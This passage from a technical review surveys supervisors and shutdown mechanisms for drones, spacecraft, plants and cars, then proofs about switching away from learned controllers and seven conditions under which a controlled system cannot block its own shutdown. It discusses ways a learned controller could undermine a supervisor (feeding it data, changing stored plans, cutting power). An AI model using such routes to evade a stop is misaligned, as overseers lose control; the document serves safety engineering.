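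Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a supervisor that uses more of the context. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report connecting it to a commercial autopilot on a drone with eight motors. If the drone loses the pilot's radio link, it flies to an assigned landing point. If satellite navigation fails, it lands immediately. If it gets close to a building, it hovers so that the pilot can take control. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes an earlier version that also reacts to the loss of the ground-station link, but only by holding position. A single "lost link" event is therefore too coarse for this supervisor, because its response depends on which link is lost.

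Before the supervisor changes the flight mode, another component checks that the autopilot can carry out the new one. This component always permits an immediate landing, but permits a flight to the assigned landing point only if navigation is working properly and the coordinates are valid. To resume the flight plan, the drone also needs the pilot to give permission with the throttle over the radio link. A separate device on isolated hardware calculates five times a second where the drone would fall if it lost all power at that moment. If the predicted fall crosses the edge of the permitted area, the supervisor orders an immediate landing.

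In 61 flights, the team only logged what the supervisor would have done. In 54 more, ending in October 2023, the supervisor's commands controlled the drone. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team did not damage any motors or disable the autopilot, to avoid losing the aircraft. Every command sent to the command-checking component in flight was valid, so it refused commands only in laboratory tests. The researchers also installed radio-controlled relays that could disconnect the supervisor from the autopilot, evidently in case the supervisor itself failed.

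### A separate system for ending the flight

PX4 can terminate a flight, but according to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, this function is not an independent flight termination system. If the power fails or the autopilot crashes completely, nothing releases the parachute. Test ranges that launch rockets, missiles and target drones need an independent system. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets the requirements for US ranges. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies an earlier edition, with minor changes, at a Swedish space centre.

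For a flight termination system, the safe state is one in which debris falls where it cannot endanger a protected area, and the vehicle need not survive. A rocket's system may rupture the propellant tanks, while an aircraft's may move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. Termination cannot be undone. For rockets with a crew, the range must build in any delay the crew needs to escape after engine shutdown and before termination.

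The termination system must keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails, and it must have its own main power source. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the standard solution combines an independent termination path with a termination command over the ordinary control link. The independent path has priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it or cause failures in it. A designer would want something close to this separation between a learned controller and its shutdown channel. However, the rule covers only the command link, and a learned controller on board might have other connections to the termination equipment.

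The range transmits a monitor tone or a stream of messages to the termination receiver as a heartbeat. A receiver with a fail-safe function arms and triggers termination automatically if it detects no signal for a set time. RCC 319 gives no general value for this time, which depends on the vehicle's performance. A second timer monitors the supply voltage, because a receiver without power cannot trigger termination. In general, the receiver must trigger termination within half the time its electronics can survive a voltage drop. One type of receiver must react to low voltage within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

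One faulty receiver could cause a spurious trip that destroys a healthy vehicle. To prevent this, designers can connect two receivers so that each sends the other an inhibit signal as long as it detects no fault. If receiver A loses the tone and B still has it, B's inhibit signal prevents A from terminating the flight. If both lose it, both inhibit signals stop and both receivers terminate the flight. This two-out-of-two vote covers low voltage as well as loss of the tone. It does not apply to termination commands, because the fail-safe function must never interfere with them.

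The Range Commanders Council also restricts protections that would be sensible elsewhere. The termination circuits may not contain a fuse that could disable them in flight, and a failed self-test must not switch a component off. A watchdog timer that shuts down part of the system in flight needs specific approval, because it might disable the equipment that has to act. In the warehouse robot, the relay releases and the robot stops if the supervisor stops working. Where termination needs a working device, the designer has to keep that device working or make its failure trigger the termination.

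### Spacecraft that wait for a command

For an uncrewed spacecraft, the main hazard is losing the mission. Nobody can reset it by hand, so a failed receiver would end contact permanently unless the spacecraft responded on its own. Its computer therefore runs a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries other hardware, such as a backup receiver or another antenna. It may also put the spacecraft into safe mode.

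In safe mode, a typical spacecraft switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits. Engineers then check its condition and restore normal operation step by step. The spacecraft still needs sensors, a computer and a way to turn, so safe mode is much more like a takeover by Sha's simple backup controller than a power cut.

On 5 April 1978, after controllers on Earth had sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week, its command-loss timer switched the spacecraft to its backup receiver, although the main one was working. The backup could no longer follow changes in the signal's frequency, so commands did not get through. Twelve hours later, the spacecraft switched back to the main receiver, which failed permanently within about half an hour. The team had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again. This time they calculated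 the frequency it was tuned to and reached the spacecraft.

The timer had tripped needlessly because someone forgot to send a routine command, and the switch to the backup receiver exposed a hidden fault in it. The same timer later restored contact after the main receiver failed. A shorter setting would have reduced the second wait but caused more needless switches whenever ground controllers were busy or had no antenna time. A week is a reasonable compromise for a spacecraft coasting between planets, but it would be far too long for a drone, which can hit something within a second.

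Engineers later loaded a reduced programme of observations into Voyager 2 so that it would carry on with the mission if its remaining receiver also failed. Other spacecraft need to continue despite faults for short periods. A spacecraft arriving at Mars has to fire its engine at a particular time, for about half an hour, or it will fly past the planet. A radio signal from Earth can take more than twenty minutes to arrive, so controllers may not be able to correct a fault in time. Engineers typically disable the automatic switch to safe mode for the manoeuvre and let the computer restart and continue after a fault, because stopping would almost certainly lose the mission.

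### Plants that have to stop in order

In his account of how the law treats stopping, Perez places the process plant's sequenced shutdown between the escalator's stop button and the railway's network of signals. A plant has to shut down in sequence because heat, pressure and unfinished reactions remain after its controls stop working. In a nuclear reactor, dropping the control rods ends the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produces about 6% of full power immediately afterwards, about 1.5% after an hour and about 0.4% after a day. In a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor, that is about 180, 45 and 12 megawatts, so cooling has to continue long after the shutdown.

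In one chemical example, a stirred tank at 60°C contains substance A, and a pump slowly adds substance B. The two react and release heat, which cooling water removes. Without cooling, reacting a full charge of B would heat the contents by 180°C. The liquid boils at 100°C, so the tank can tolerate a rise of 40°C. If the cooling fails when 30% of the full charge is in the tank unreacted, the temperature can rise by 0.30 × 180 = 54°C, enough to boil the liquid. With 10% unreacted, it can rise by only 18°C.

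Suppose the supervisor trips with 30% unreacted, because the temperature is too high or the control computer has stopped sending signals. It shuts the feed valve at once, since more B would add to the problem, but leaves the stirrer and the cooling running. If half of the remaining B reacts every ten minutes, the unreacted share falls below the critical 22% after a little over four minutes and reaches 10% after about sixteen. The supervisor may stop the stirrer only then, when the share is below the critical level by some margin. Cooling the tank far below its usual temperature might not help, because the reaction would slow and the B would stay unreacted for longer.

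Stopping the stirrer first could be dangerous because the liquids may separate, leaving B to collect in a layer without reacting. Restarting the stirrer would then mix in all of that B at once. The sequence therefore needs another branch for stirrer failure, such as flooding the tank with cold solvent. The return to normal operation also follows a fixed order, in which an operator takes a sample to confirm that little B remains, checks the cooling, resets the trip and restarts the feed at a low rate.

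The earlier principle of acting on the loss of a supply still works here, but it has to be applied to each device separately. When the air supply fails, one spring closes the feed valve and another opens the cooling valve. A spring cannot keep a stirrer turning, so the stirrer needs backup power.

A learned controller that sets the feed rate also influences how hard the plant is to stop. If it feeds B quickly into a tank that is slightly too cold, unreacted material builds up, possibly without triggering a temperature alarm. To guarantee the contents cannot boil even if the cooling fails, the supervisor has to keep the unreacted share below 22% during normal operation. It therefore needs its own measurements of flow and temperature and must intervene well before anything looks wrong.

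### Cars that have to find a place to stop

A car can stop safely in a car park but perhaps not in the fast lane of a motorway. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In highly automated cars, the driving system must reach this state without a driver's help.

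UN Regulation No. 157 specifies times for a less automated system, which keeps the car in its lane and lets the driver do something else until it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins its stopping manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the signal, although a severe failure may justify starting sooner. It slows down within its lane at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 while braking. After such a stop, the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the car.

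A driverless car can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or continue to the next exit. Better stopping places usually take more driving to reach, so more of the car's equipment must still work. A car that can no longer detect traffic on its right may do better to brake in its lane than to cross another one. The right choice also depends on what has just happened. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car that had hit a pedestrian pulled over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over would have been a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition if nobody had been under the car.

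In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. For example, the car might stop at a blocked lane and send images to an assistant, who confirms that it may use the opposite lane. The car still drives itself, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes over the link. If the link is lost, a remotely driven car must respond within a fraction of a second, but a car with remote assistance can keep driving, provided that it can reach a minimal risk condition without advice.

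Such a fleet could still have a common-cause failure. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights might trigger help requests from hundreds of cars within a few minutes, and might also disable part of the mobile network. The waiting cars would then block the road for ambulances, even though each car met its own criteria for waiting safely.

### What a supervisor has to know

The table sets the systems side by side. The reactor row refers to the worked example.

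| System | Trigger | Waiting time | Safe state | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with PX4 | no signal from the operator | a short timeout, then a set time in *Hold* | usually on the ground, at home or below its position | operator changes the flight mode |
| Flight termination receiver | no command signal, or low voltage | set for each vehicle; milliseconds for voltage | debris clear of protected areas | none |
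| Voyager 2 in 1978 | no command from Earth | one week | listening on another receiver | a command from Earth |
| Stirred reactor | high temperature or silent control computer | none for the feed; about sixteen minutes for the stirrer | too little unreacted material to boil | sample, reset, slow restart |
| Car under UN Regulation No. 157 | driver ignores a request to take over | normally ten seconds | stationary in its lane with hazard lights on | driver restarts the car |

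The warehouse supervisor could work with a laser scanner and a wheel sensor. Most of the supervisors in this table also need information about the system's location, state or surroundings, and a mistake in that information can make the chosen action dangerous, as when a drone flies to the wrong place because its home position is wrong.

Missing information may be harder to notice than wrong information. PX4 has a function that sends a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to return. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, there may be no estimate of the remaining flight time, in which case the function never triggers and gives no warning. Ancel and colleagues made their supervisor report when expected data had stopped arriving, so that missing data would not be mistaken for a sign of safety.

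The Range Commanders Council requires at least two adequate and independent tracking sources for termination systems that decide on board whether to end a flight. If one source is a navigation unit that the vehicle also uses for guidance, an independent source must confirm its data after every critical event in the flight. This demanding rule seems suitable for a learned controller, which might otherwise influence the supervisor through the data. In PX4, for example, the remaining flight time can come from a message sent by another component. If that component were the learned controller's computer, an error there could delay the return without blocking any stop command.

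Designers can reduce the need for live information by preparing the surroundings. A test range evacuates the area where debris may fall, so the termination receiver needs no information about people on the ground. A fleet operator could restrict its cars to roads with a usable shoulder. The restriction would make the supervisor simpler, but safety would then depend on the operator following it.

Operating practice provides good evidence that engineers can build such mechanisms and use them for decades, even in places nobody can visit for repairs. It provides much less evidence of how often the mechanisms fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times a mechanism had to act as well as how many times it failed, and operators seldom publish the first number. For example, there is normally no public record when a drone loses its link and lands at home.

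RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, but normally treats this requirement as met if the developer follows its rules on design and testing. Demonstrating that reliability by testing alone would take 2,995 independent trials without a failure, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. By the same calculation, 54 trials without a failure, as many as the NASA team's flights under the supervisor's control, would support a reliability of only about 0.946. Those trials would also be weak evidence about a controller that keeps learning, because its later behaviour could create situations that the earlier flights never included.

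## What has been proved about switching away from a learned controller

If the model of the machine is right, a proof can cover every command the controller could give, whereas a flight without incident is evidence about the commands the controller gave on that flight. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses commands, so it stays valid if the controller keeps learning.

### A vehicle, a wall and a proof by induction

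In Sha's Simplex architecture, the rule for switching to the backup controller depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, define such a region as one that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in command. The learned controller may act as long as its next command cannot take the system out of the region.

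Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at speed *v*. The learned controller can accelerate it by at most *a*, the backup controller brakes at *b* until it stops, and the supervisor decides once every *t* seconds. The vehicle needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the recoverable region is every state where the gap to the wall is at least that long. The vehicle's margin is the gap minus the stopping distance.

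In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can for a whole period. The vehicle then covers *vt* + *at*²/2 and ends the period at speed *v* + *at*, from which it still has to be able to stop. The learned controller may therefore keep command for one more period only if

gap ≥ *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

At a speed of 10 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, this distance is 1 + 0.01 + 10.4, or about 11.4 metres.

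The proof that the vehicle never hits the wall is by induction over the decisions. It shows that if the margin is not negative at one decision, it is not negative at the next. If the gap passes the test, the next margin cannot be negative, because the test allows for the hardest acceleration, and any gentler command leaves a longer gap and a lower speed. If the gap fails the test, the backup controller brakes. Braking for *s* seconds shortens the gap and the remaining stopping distance by the same amount, *vs* − *bs*²/2, so the margin does not change. A vehicle that starts with a margin of zero or more therefore has one at every decision. It cannot hit the wall between decisions because it only rolls forward, so the gap is shortest at the end of each period.

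The argument depends on the network only through *a*, so the conclusion holds even if the network is badly trained, broken or designed to hit the wall. In the worst case the vehicle stops just as it touches the wall, so a designer would add some distance.

### Why checking the next state fails

A simpler rule would let the learned controller continue whenever the vehicle will still be short of the wall after the next period. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 1.1 metres, this rule permits another period of acceleration, which leaves the vehicle 9 centimetres from the wall. The supervisor brakes only then, and the vehicle hits the wall at almost full speed.

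Even a longer lookahead is too short at high enough speeds, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A supervisor that looks one second ahead would let a vehicle at 20 metres per second accelerate with a gap of 21.5 metres, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 15 metres per second. If the vehicle has a top speed, some lookahead is long enough, but to find it the designer has to calculate the stopping distance, which amounts to calculating the recoverable region.

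Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that no switching rule with a fixed lookahead works for every system. In their counterexample, the learned controller's command leads to a state that is still safe, but from there both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A longer lookahead also fails if the path between those two states is made long enough. They call fixed-lookahead rules popular, which makes this result worrying. They also prove, by the same induction as for the vehicle, that switching at the edge of a recoverable region is safe in any deterministic system with finitely many states.

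The vehicle's guarantee depends on the value of *b*. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared. The supervisor, still calculating with 5, permits a period of acceleration 11.4 metres from the wall. This leaves the vehicle 10.4 metres, but it needs 17.3 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.5 metres per second even though the supervisor followed its rule. With the true value, the supervisor would have intervened at 18.4 metres. A designer has to calculate with the weakest braking that can occur, so on a dry floor the vehicle will brake seven metres earlier than necessary.

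A recoverable region can also be too restrictive for reasons unrelated to the numbers. Miller and colleagues describe a case where the learned controller leaves the region and always returns on its own, although the backup controller could not have brought the system back. The switching rule forbids this harmless detour. To permit such detours, they train the rule itself by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unsafe states so large that no later reward can offset it. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.995, total rewards are worth at most 200, and a penalty of about 1,500 is still worth 200 when discounted over 400 steps.

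Their theorem applies to the best possible switching policy under this penalty. Training may not find that policy, and the team chose among its trained networks by testing which ones stayed safe. The supervisor is therefore itself a learned component, which removes most of the reason for using one.

### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Proving in advance that a backup controller works from every state in a region can be very hard. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the supervisor instead checks one plan at a time. In each period, the learned controller proposes a command, and an unverified backup controller adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The supervisor runs the whole plan through a model. If the system stays safe to the end of the plan, and would stay safe if the last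 command were repeated forever, the supervisor replaces the stored plan with this one. It then carries out the first command of whichever plan is stored.

The vehicle's plan might be to accelerate for one period, then brake to a standstill and stay there. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres, the supervisor accepts this plan. One period later the gap is 11 metres, so the supervisor rejects a new plan of the same kind and continues with the stored one, whose next command is to brake.

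The proof is by induction. The system starts with a plan that is safe forever, and a new plan replaces it only after passing the same check. If no new plan passes, the rest of the old plan is still safe forever after its first command is carried out. The supervisor therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong or too slow. A supervisor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full command under three conditions. Each of its commands must leave some safe plan available, the backup controller must always find such a plan, and the supervisor must accept every safe plan.

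Miller and colleagues disagree with the first theorem, stating in their comparison of methods that Black-Box Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup controller can recover from every safe state. That condition would be necessary if the supervisor checked only a limited stretch of each plan. But Mehmood and colleagues define the check to cover all future time, and their proof seems sound without that condition. Such a check is easy to carry out for a vehicle that can stop, but much harder for an aircraft.

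In the main simulation, F-16s started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that compressed a collision-avoidance table designed for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft without the supervisor, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the supervisor, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The supervisor accepted a plan only if it ended with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. The initial plan was for all of them to circle clockwise forever.

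A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation where the supervisor's model and the simulated aircraft are identical, but it would not be enough in real air. Computing time is also a concern. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single laptop simulating all fifteen in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A slow check would not endanger the aircraft, since they would continue with their stored plans, but they might spend much of their time circling.

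### Shields for discrete actions

When a controller chooses from a short list of actions, a computer can work out in advance which ones to block. Engineers call the resulting supervisor a shield. Suppose the vehicle's gap is a whole number of cells and its speed is between 0 and 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the vehicle moves forward by the new speed.

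The computer first crosses out every state in which the vehicle hits the wall whatever the controller does. These are speed 3 with a gap of 0 or 1, and speed 2 with a gap of 0. It then crosses out every state from which all remaining actions lead to a crossed-out state. This removes speed 3 with a gap of 2, because even braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0. A third pass removes nothing more, so the calculation is complete. During operation, the shield blocks any action that leads to a crossed-out state. At speed 2 with a gap of 5, for example, it blocks acceleration but lets the controller keep its speed or brake.

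If a person can also move, the calculation becomes a game. The computer crosses out a state if, for every action of the controller, the person has some move that leads to a crossed-out state. Unlike Simplex, a shield isn't tied to a particular backup controller, so it permits every action that leaves some way of staying safe. The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly as vehicles are added. With 20 possible gaps and 4 speeds, one vehicle has 80 states, but five have more than three billion. Miller and colleagues point out that adding a shield only after training doesn't guarantee the best performance, presumably because the controller never learned to work within the restrictions.

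### Filters based on barrier functions

A filter changes the learned controller's command by as little as safety requires. It applies to systems whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g* describes how strongly the command acts on it. The designer chooses a barrier function *h*(*x*) that is negative in every unsafe state. The filter then picks the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies

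*L_f h* + *L_g h* · *u* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

*L_f h* is the gradient of *h* multiplied by *f*, and gives the rate at which *h* changes because of the system's own motion. *L_g h* is the gradient of *h* multiplied by *g*, and *L_g h* · *u* is the rate of change that the command adds. α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore limits how fast *h* can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as *h* does, so a system that starts with *h* ≥ 0 never reaches a state where *h* is negative.

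For the vehicle, the margin can serve as *h*. The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, and the stopping distance grows at the rate *vu*/*b*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ *b*α(*h*)/*v* − *b*. With α(*h*) = *h* and a speed of 10 metres per second, this is *u* ≤ *h*/2 − 5. The vehicle may accelerate at the full 2 metres per second squared until the gap shrinks to 24 metres. At 20 metres it may not accelerate, and at 10 metres it must brake fully.

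Other choices of *h* fail. If *h* is the gap, *L_g h* is zero, because acceleration affects the gap only by first changing the speed. The command then drops out of the condition, and the filter has nothing to adjust. If *h* is the gap minus the distance the vehicle covers in one second, the filter at *h* = 0 requires a braking deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver. More generally, there may be no permitted command left when the system has limited actuators or several constraints to satisfy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of filters.

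The proof also assumes continuous time, but a computer holds each command for a whole period. With the much steeper α(*h*) = 20*h*, the filter lets the vehicle keep its speed at a margin of 0.5 metres. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is a metre closer to the wall and the margin is −0.5 metres.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to construct a barrier function that respects the limits of the actuators. The method starts from a small set of states, such as level flight at a safe height, in which a backup manoeuvre can hold the aircraft indefinitely. A computer simulates the manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. *h* is the smallest safety margin along the way or the margin by which the aircraft ends up inside the small set, whichever is lower. If *h* is not negative, the manoeuvre works from the current state. Because the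 simulation uses only commands the aircraft can carry out, the theorem holds even when control surfaces and engines have hard limits.

Their supervisor, which they flew on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre's instead of searching for the smallest change. The weight λ rises from 0, where the pilot's command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup manoeuvre takes over. Jäger and colleagues warn that blended commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it. This shouldn't break the guarantee if λ reaches 1 before the aircraft leaves the region from which the backup manoeuvre works, but it could make flight near the edge of that region awkward.

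### Switching, filtering and latching

The table shows the acceleration that reaches the motors, in metres per second squared, when the learned controller keeps outputting 2. The filter uses α(*h*) = *h*.

| Situation | Switching | Filter | Latched switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, gap of 30 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 m/s, gap of 20 m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 m/s, gap of 15 m | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 10 m/s, gap of 11 m | −5 | −4.5 | −5 |
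| standing still after an intervention, path now clear | 2 | 2 | 0 until someone resets it |

The filter intervenes early and gently, although a steeper α would make it intervene later. It also leaves the learned controller partly in control. If the vehicle could steer, for example, the filter might slow the vehicle and pass on the steering commands unchanged. This is useful when the learned controller is basically competent but sometimes goes too close to a limit.

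A filter is less useful when the controller has broken down, because it protects only against the hazards that *h* describes. If the controller starts to misread its camera images, it may steer towards a ladder that nobody included in *h*, and the filter would still pass its commands. A latch takes the controller out of command altogether. Its proof is also the simplest of the three, since only the backup controller acts after the trip. The designer must show that the backup controller can hold the safe state until someone arrives, which is easy for a vehicle on a level floor and impossible for an aircraft with limited fuel.

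A latch also limits how often the system relies on the model during an intervention, when an error could cause a collision. Suppose the brakes are weaker than the model assumes in one intervention out of 10,000. A learned controller that reaches the boundary once a minute, and regains control each time, would cause a collision about once a week. If a person has to walk over and press reset after each intervention, somebody will probably investigate long before a collision occurs. A designer could combine the two methods by filtering routine commands and latching after several interventions in an hour, or as soon as the filter finds no permitted command.

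### When control may return

In the vehicle example, the learned controller gets command back as soon as the gap passes the test again. Suppose the vehicle starts at 10 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres, and the learned controller always accelerates. It keeps command for a tenth of a second. The backup controller then brakes for 1.3 seconds, until the speed is 3.7 metres per second and the gap, now just under 2 metres, passes the test again. The learned controller accelerates for another tenth of a second, and the backup controller then brakes until the vehicle is almost at the wall. The vehicle covers the last few centimetres in jerks.

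Each of these handovers is safe according to the proof, but the proof ignores the time real brakes need to engage. The handovers are also unpleasant for passengers and wear out the brakes. The oscillation can continue indefinitely if the system doesn't come to rest at the boundary. Maderbacher and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks, using a stand-in for the learned controller that always called for a high inflow. Once the tanks were nearly full, control switched rapidly between the two controllers. Jäger and colleagues note that filters have a similar problem when small fluctuations turn a constraint on and off.

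The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means returning control only once the system is well inside the region. Jäger and colleagues wait until a mobile robot has entered a small ellipse of states around its planned path. Scaling the ellipse by 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 made no systematic difference in their simulations, probably because the robot's recoverable region extended well beyond the ellipse. They justify the return with a theorem about switching between stable controllers, but it can cover only the backup controllers, since nobody has shown that the learned one is stable. After the return, safety again depends on the check before each command.

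Black-Box Simplex returns control to the learned controller as soon as a new plan passes the supervisor's check, with no hysteresis. Its safety theorem permits this, and in one simulation twelve robots reached their destinations even though the supervisor rejected ten proposals on the way. For a vehicle with people nearby, a stricter rule seems sensible, such as requiring both a minimum time under the backup controller and a larger margin.

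### Building the recoverable region during operation

Calculated recoverable regions tend to be smaller than the true ones, because the calculation has to overestimate where the system might go. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that leads outside the region, the supervisor calculates where the backup controller would take the system from there. If every path avoids unsafe states and either returns to the region or settles into a new cycle, the supervisor adds the states on those paths to the region.

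In the paper's example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. The learned controller pushes the quantity upwards, and the first extension moves the region's upper limit to 4. Extending it to 6 fails because the backup controller would let the quantity rise from there past 8. The method then searches for a repair, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. Two "down" commands are enough, and after one more repair the region reaches 8. Both kinds of addition provably preserve the two defining conditions of a recoverable region. The learned controller therefore influences where the region grows, but it cannot cause an unsafe state to be added as long as the model is correct.

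In a simulated racing car, extending the region took less than a second, and checking a command without extending it took about 10 milliseconds. If the calculation takes too long, the backup controller can drive in the meantime and the supervisor can add the result later. Repairs were much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so the paper recommends making repairs in a simulator before deployment. The car model ignores acceleration and lets the speed change instantly, so it leaves out stopping distance, which was the difficulty in the wall example.

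Jäger and colleagues study a robot whose backup controller must keep it within a metre of its path. Whether the controller can do this depends on how sharply the path bends, so they do the slow computation in advance, finding the states from which the controller succeeds for each narrow range of curvature. During operation, the robot uses only the states common to the sets for every curvature it may meet during a recovery. The resulting region is larger than a single set valid for every bend, and the decision takes 0.03 milliseconds on average. However, the robot must know the curvature ahead, and an estimate that smooths out noise can miss a sharp bend, which would make the region too large.

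The same study shows how much the result depends on the model. In 4,000 simulated runs with the model from the proof, checking one control period ahead kept the robot within a metre of its path. With the same check in a simulator that added wheel slip, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres, and keeping it within the limit required checking ten periods ahead. The real robot needed a check even further ahead in some configurations. These horizons were found by trial, so the proof does not cover them.

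*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies the idea to barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. Checking such a function over the whole state space quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with six state variables needs a trillion points, while a single path through that space needs only about a hundred. The paper's monitor therefore checks only the states the system could soon reach.

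The proof requires each check to cover the next 2ε + *H* seconds and finish within ε seconds, where ε is the time between the monitor's observations and *H* is the time a fail-safe response needs. The vehicle takes 2 seconds to brake from 10 metres per second, so with ten observations a second, each check would have to cover 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. A warning then comes early enough to start braking, but a separate proof has to show that braking from that state leads to safety.

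### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | How it can fail for the vehicle | What recent work changes |
|---|---|---|
| The backup controller works throughout the region | it brakes too late from some states | Mehmood and colleagues check each plan instead; Maderbacher and colleagues repair the controller |
| The plant model is correct | the floor is wet | Mehmood and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues allow for a range of conditions, which the designer must specify |
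| The sensors are accurate | the measured speed is too low | Mehmood and colleagues check all states within a given measurement error |
| Decisions arrive on time | the check takes longer than a period | Mehmood and colleagues fall back on the stored plan; Henzinger and colleagues state a deadline |
| The actuators work | the brakes fail | nothing in these papers |
| The system starts inside the region | a person steps out close in front | nothing in these papers, though a larger region helps |

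Known, limited errors are fairly easy to allow for. If the measured gap may be wrong by 0.3 metres and the measured speed by 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle's 11.4 metres become 12.8. A 0.2-second delay before the brakes engage adds about 2 metres. Mehmood and colleagues do the equivalent for seven robots by calculating with sets of possible states, which took about 2 milliseconds. A fixed list of commands cannot correct for a disturbance, so the sets grow along the plan and long plans become hard to accept.

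Such an allowance does not cover a sensor that misses the wall completely. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a Simplex supervisor beneath controllers built on large language and vision models. They call uncertainty about what the sensors show an open problem, and suggest that perception components should report "unknown" instead of guessing. This would help a supervisor that slows down on receiving "unknown", provided that the component can detect when it lacks the information to answer.

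The starting condition is easy to overlook when the obstacle is a wall, because a wall doesn't move. If a person steps out 5 metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, the vehicle is suddenly outside the recoverable region. It needs 10 metres to stop, so even if it brakes immediately it will hit the person at about 7 metres per second. The proof doesn't cover this case because its induction starts from a recoverable state. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to model everything that could appear, which near a blind corner means limiting the speed before anyone is in sight.

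Like Sha's original guarantees, these theorems require separation. They do not apply if the learned controller can change the stored plan, the sensor readings or the signal to the brakes.

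## Conditions under which the controlled system cannot block a shutdown

The separation between the learned controller and the switch must hold for every command, message and movement available to the controller. Nobody can test all of these, but a reviewer can inspect each part that a stop depends on to see whether the controller can reach it.

### Seven conditions

| Condition | What the reviewer checks on the warehouse robot |
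|---|---|
| The controller cannot hold back the stop signal or forge the permission to keep moving | The button's wire runs straight to the supervisor, and the network's computer does not hold the key for the operator's heartbeats |
| The controller cannot change the supervisor's program, settings or memory | The supervisor is a separate computer, and loading new software requires a key switch on the chassis |
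| The supervisor has its own sensors | The laser scanner and wheel sensor connect only to the supervisor |
| The controller cannot use up or cut off the energy needed for stopping | Springs apply the brakes |
| The controller cannot bypass the final cut-off | All motor current passes through the supervisor's contact |
| A person or device outside the controlled system can trigger the stop | The button and the operator's station work without help from the network |
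| The stop takes effect while the system is still in the recoverable region | The inner zone is at least as deep as the stopping distance at the highest speed the supervisor allows |

If all seven conditions hold, the network cannot interrupt the chain from the button to the wheels. It can still cause a stop, for example by going silent. That may be a nuisance, but it does not weaken the shutdown, so the reviewer only has to look for ways the network could keep the robot moving.

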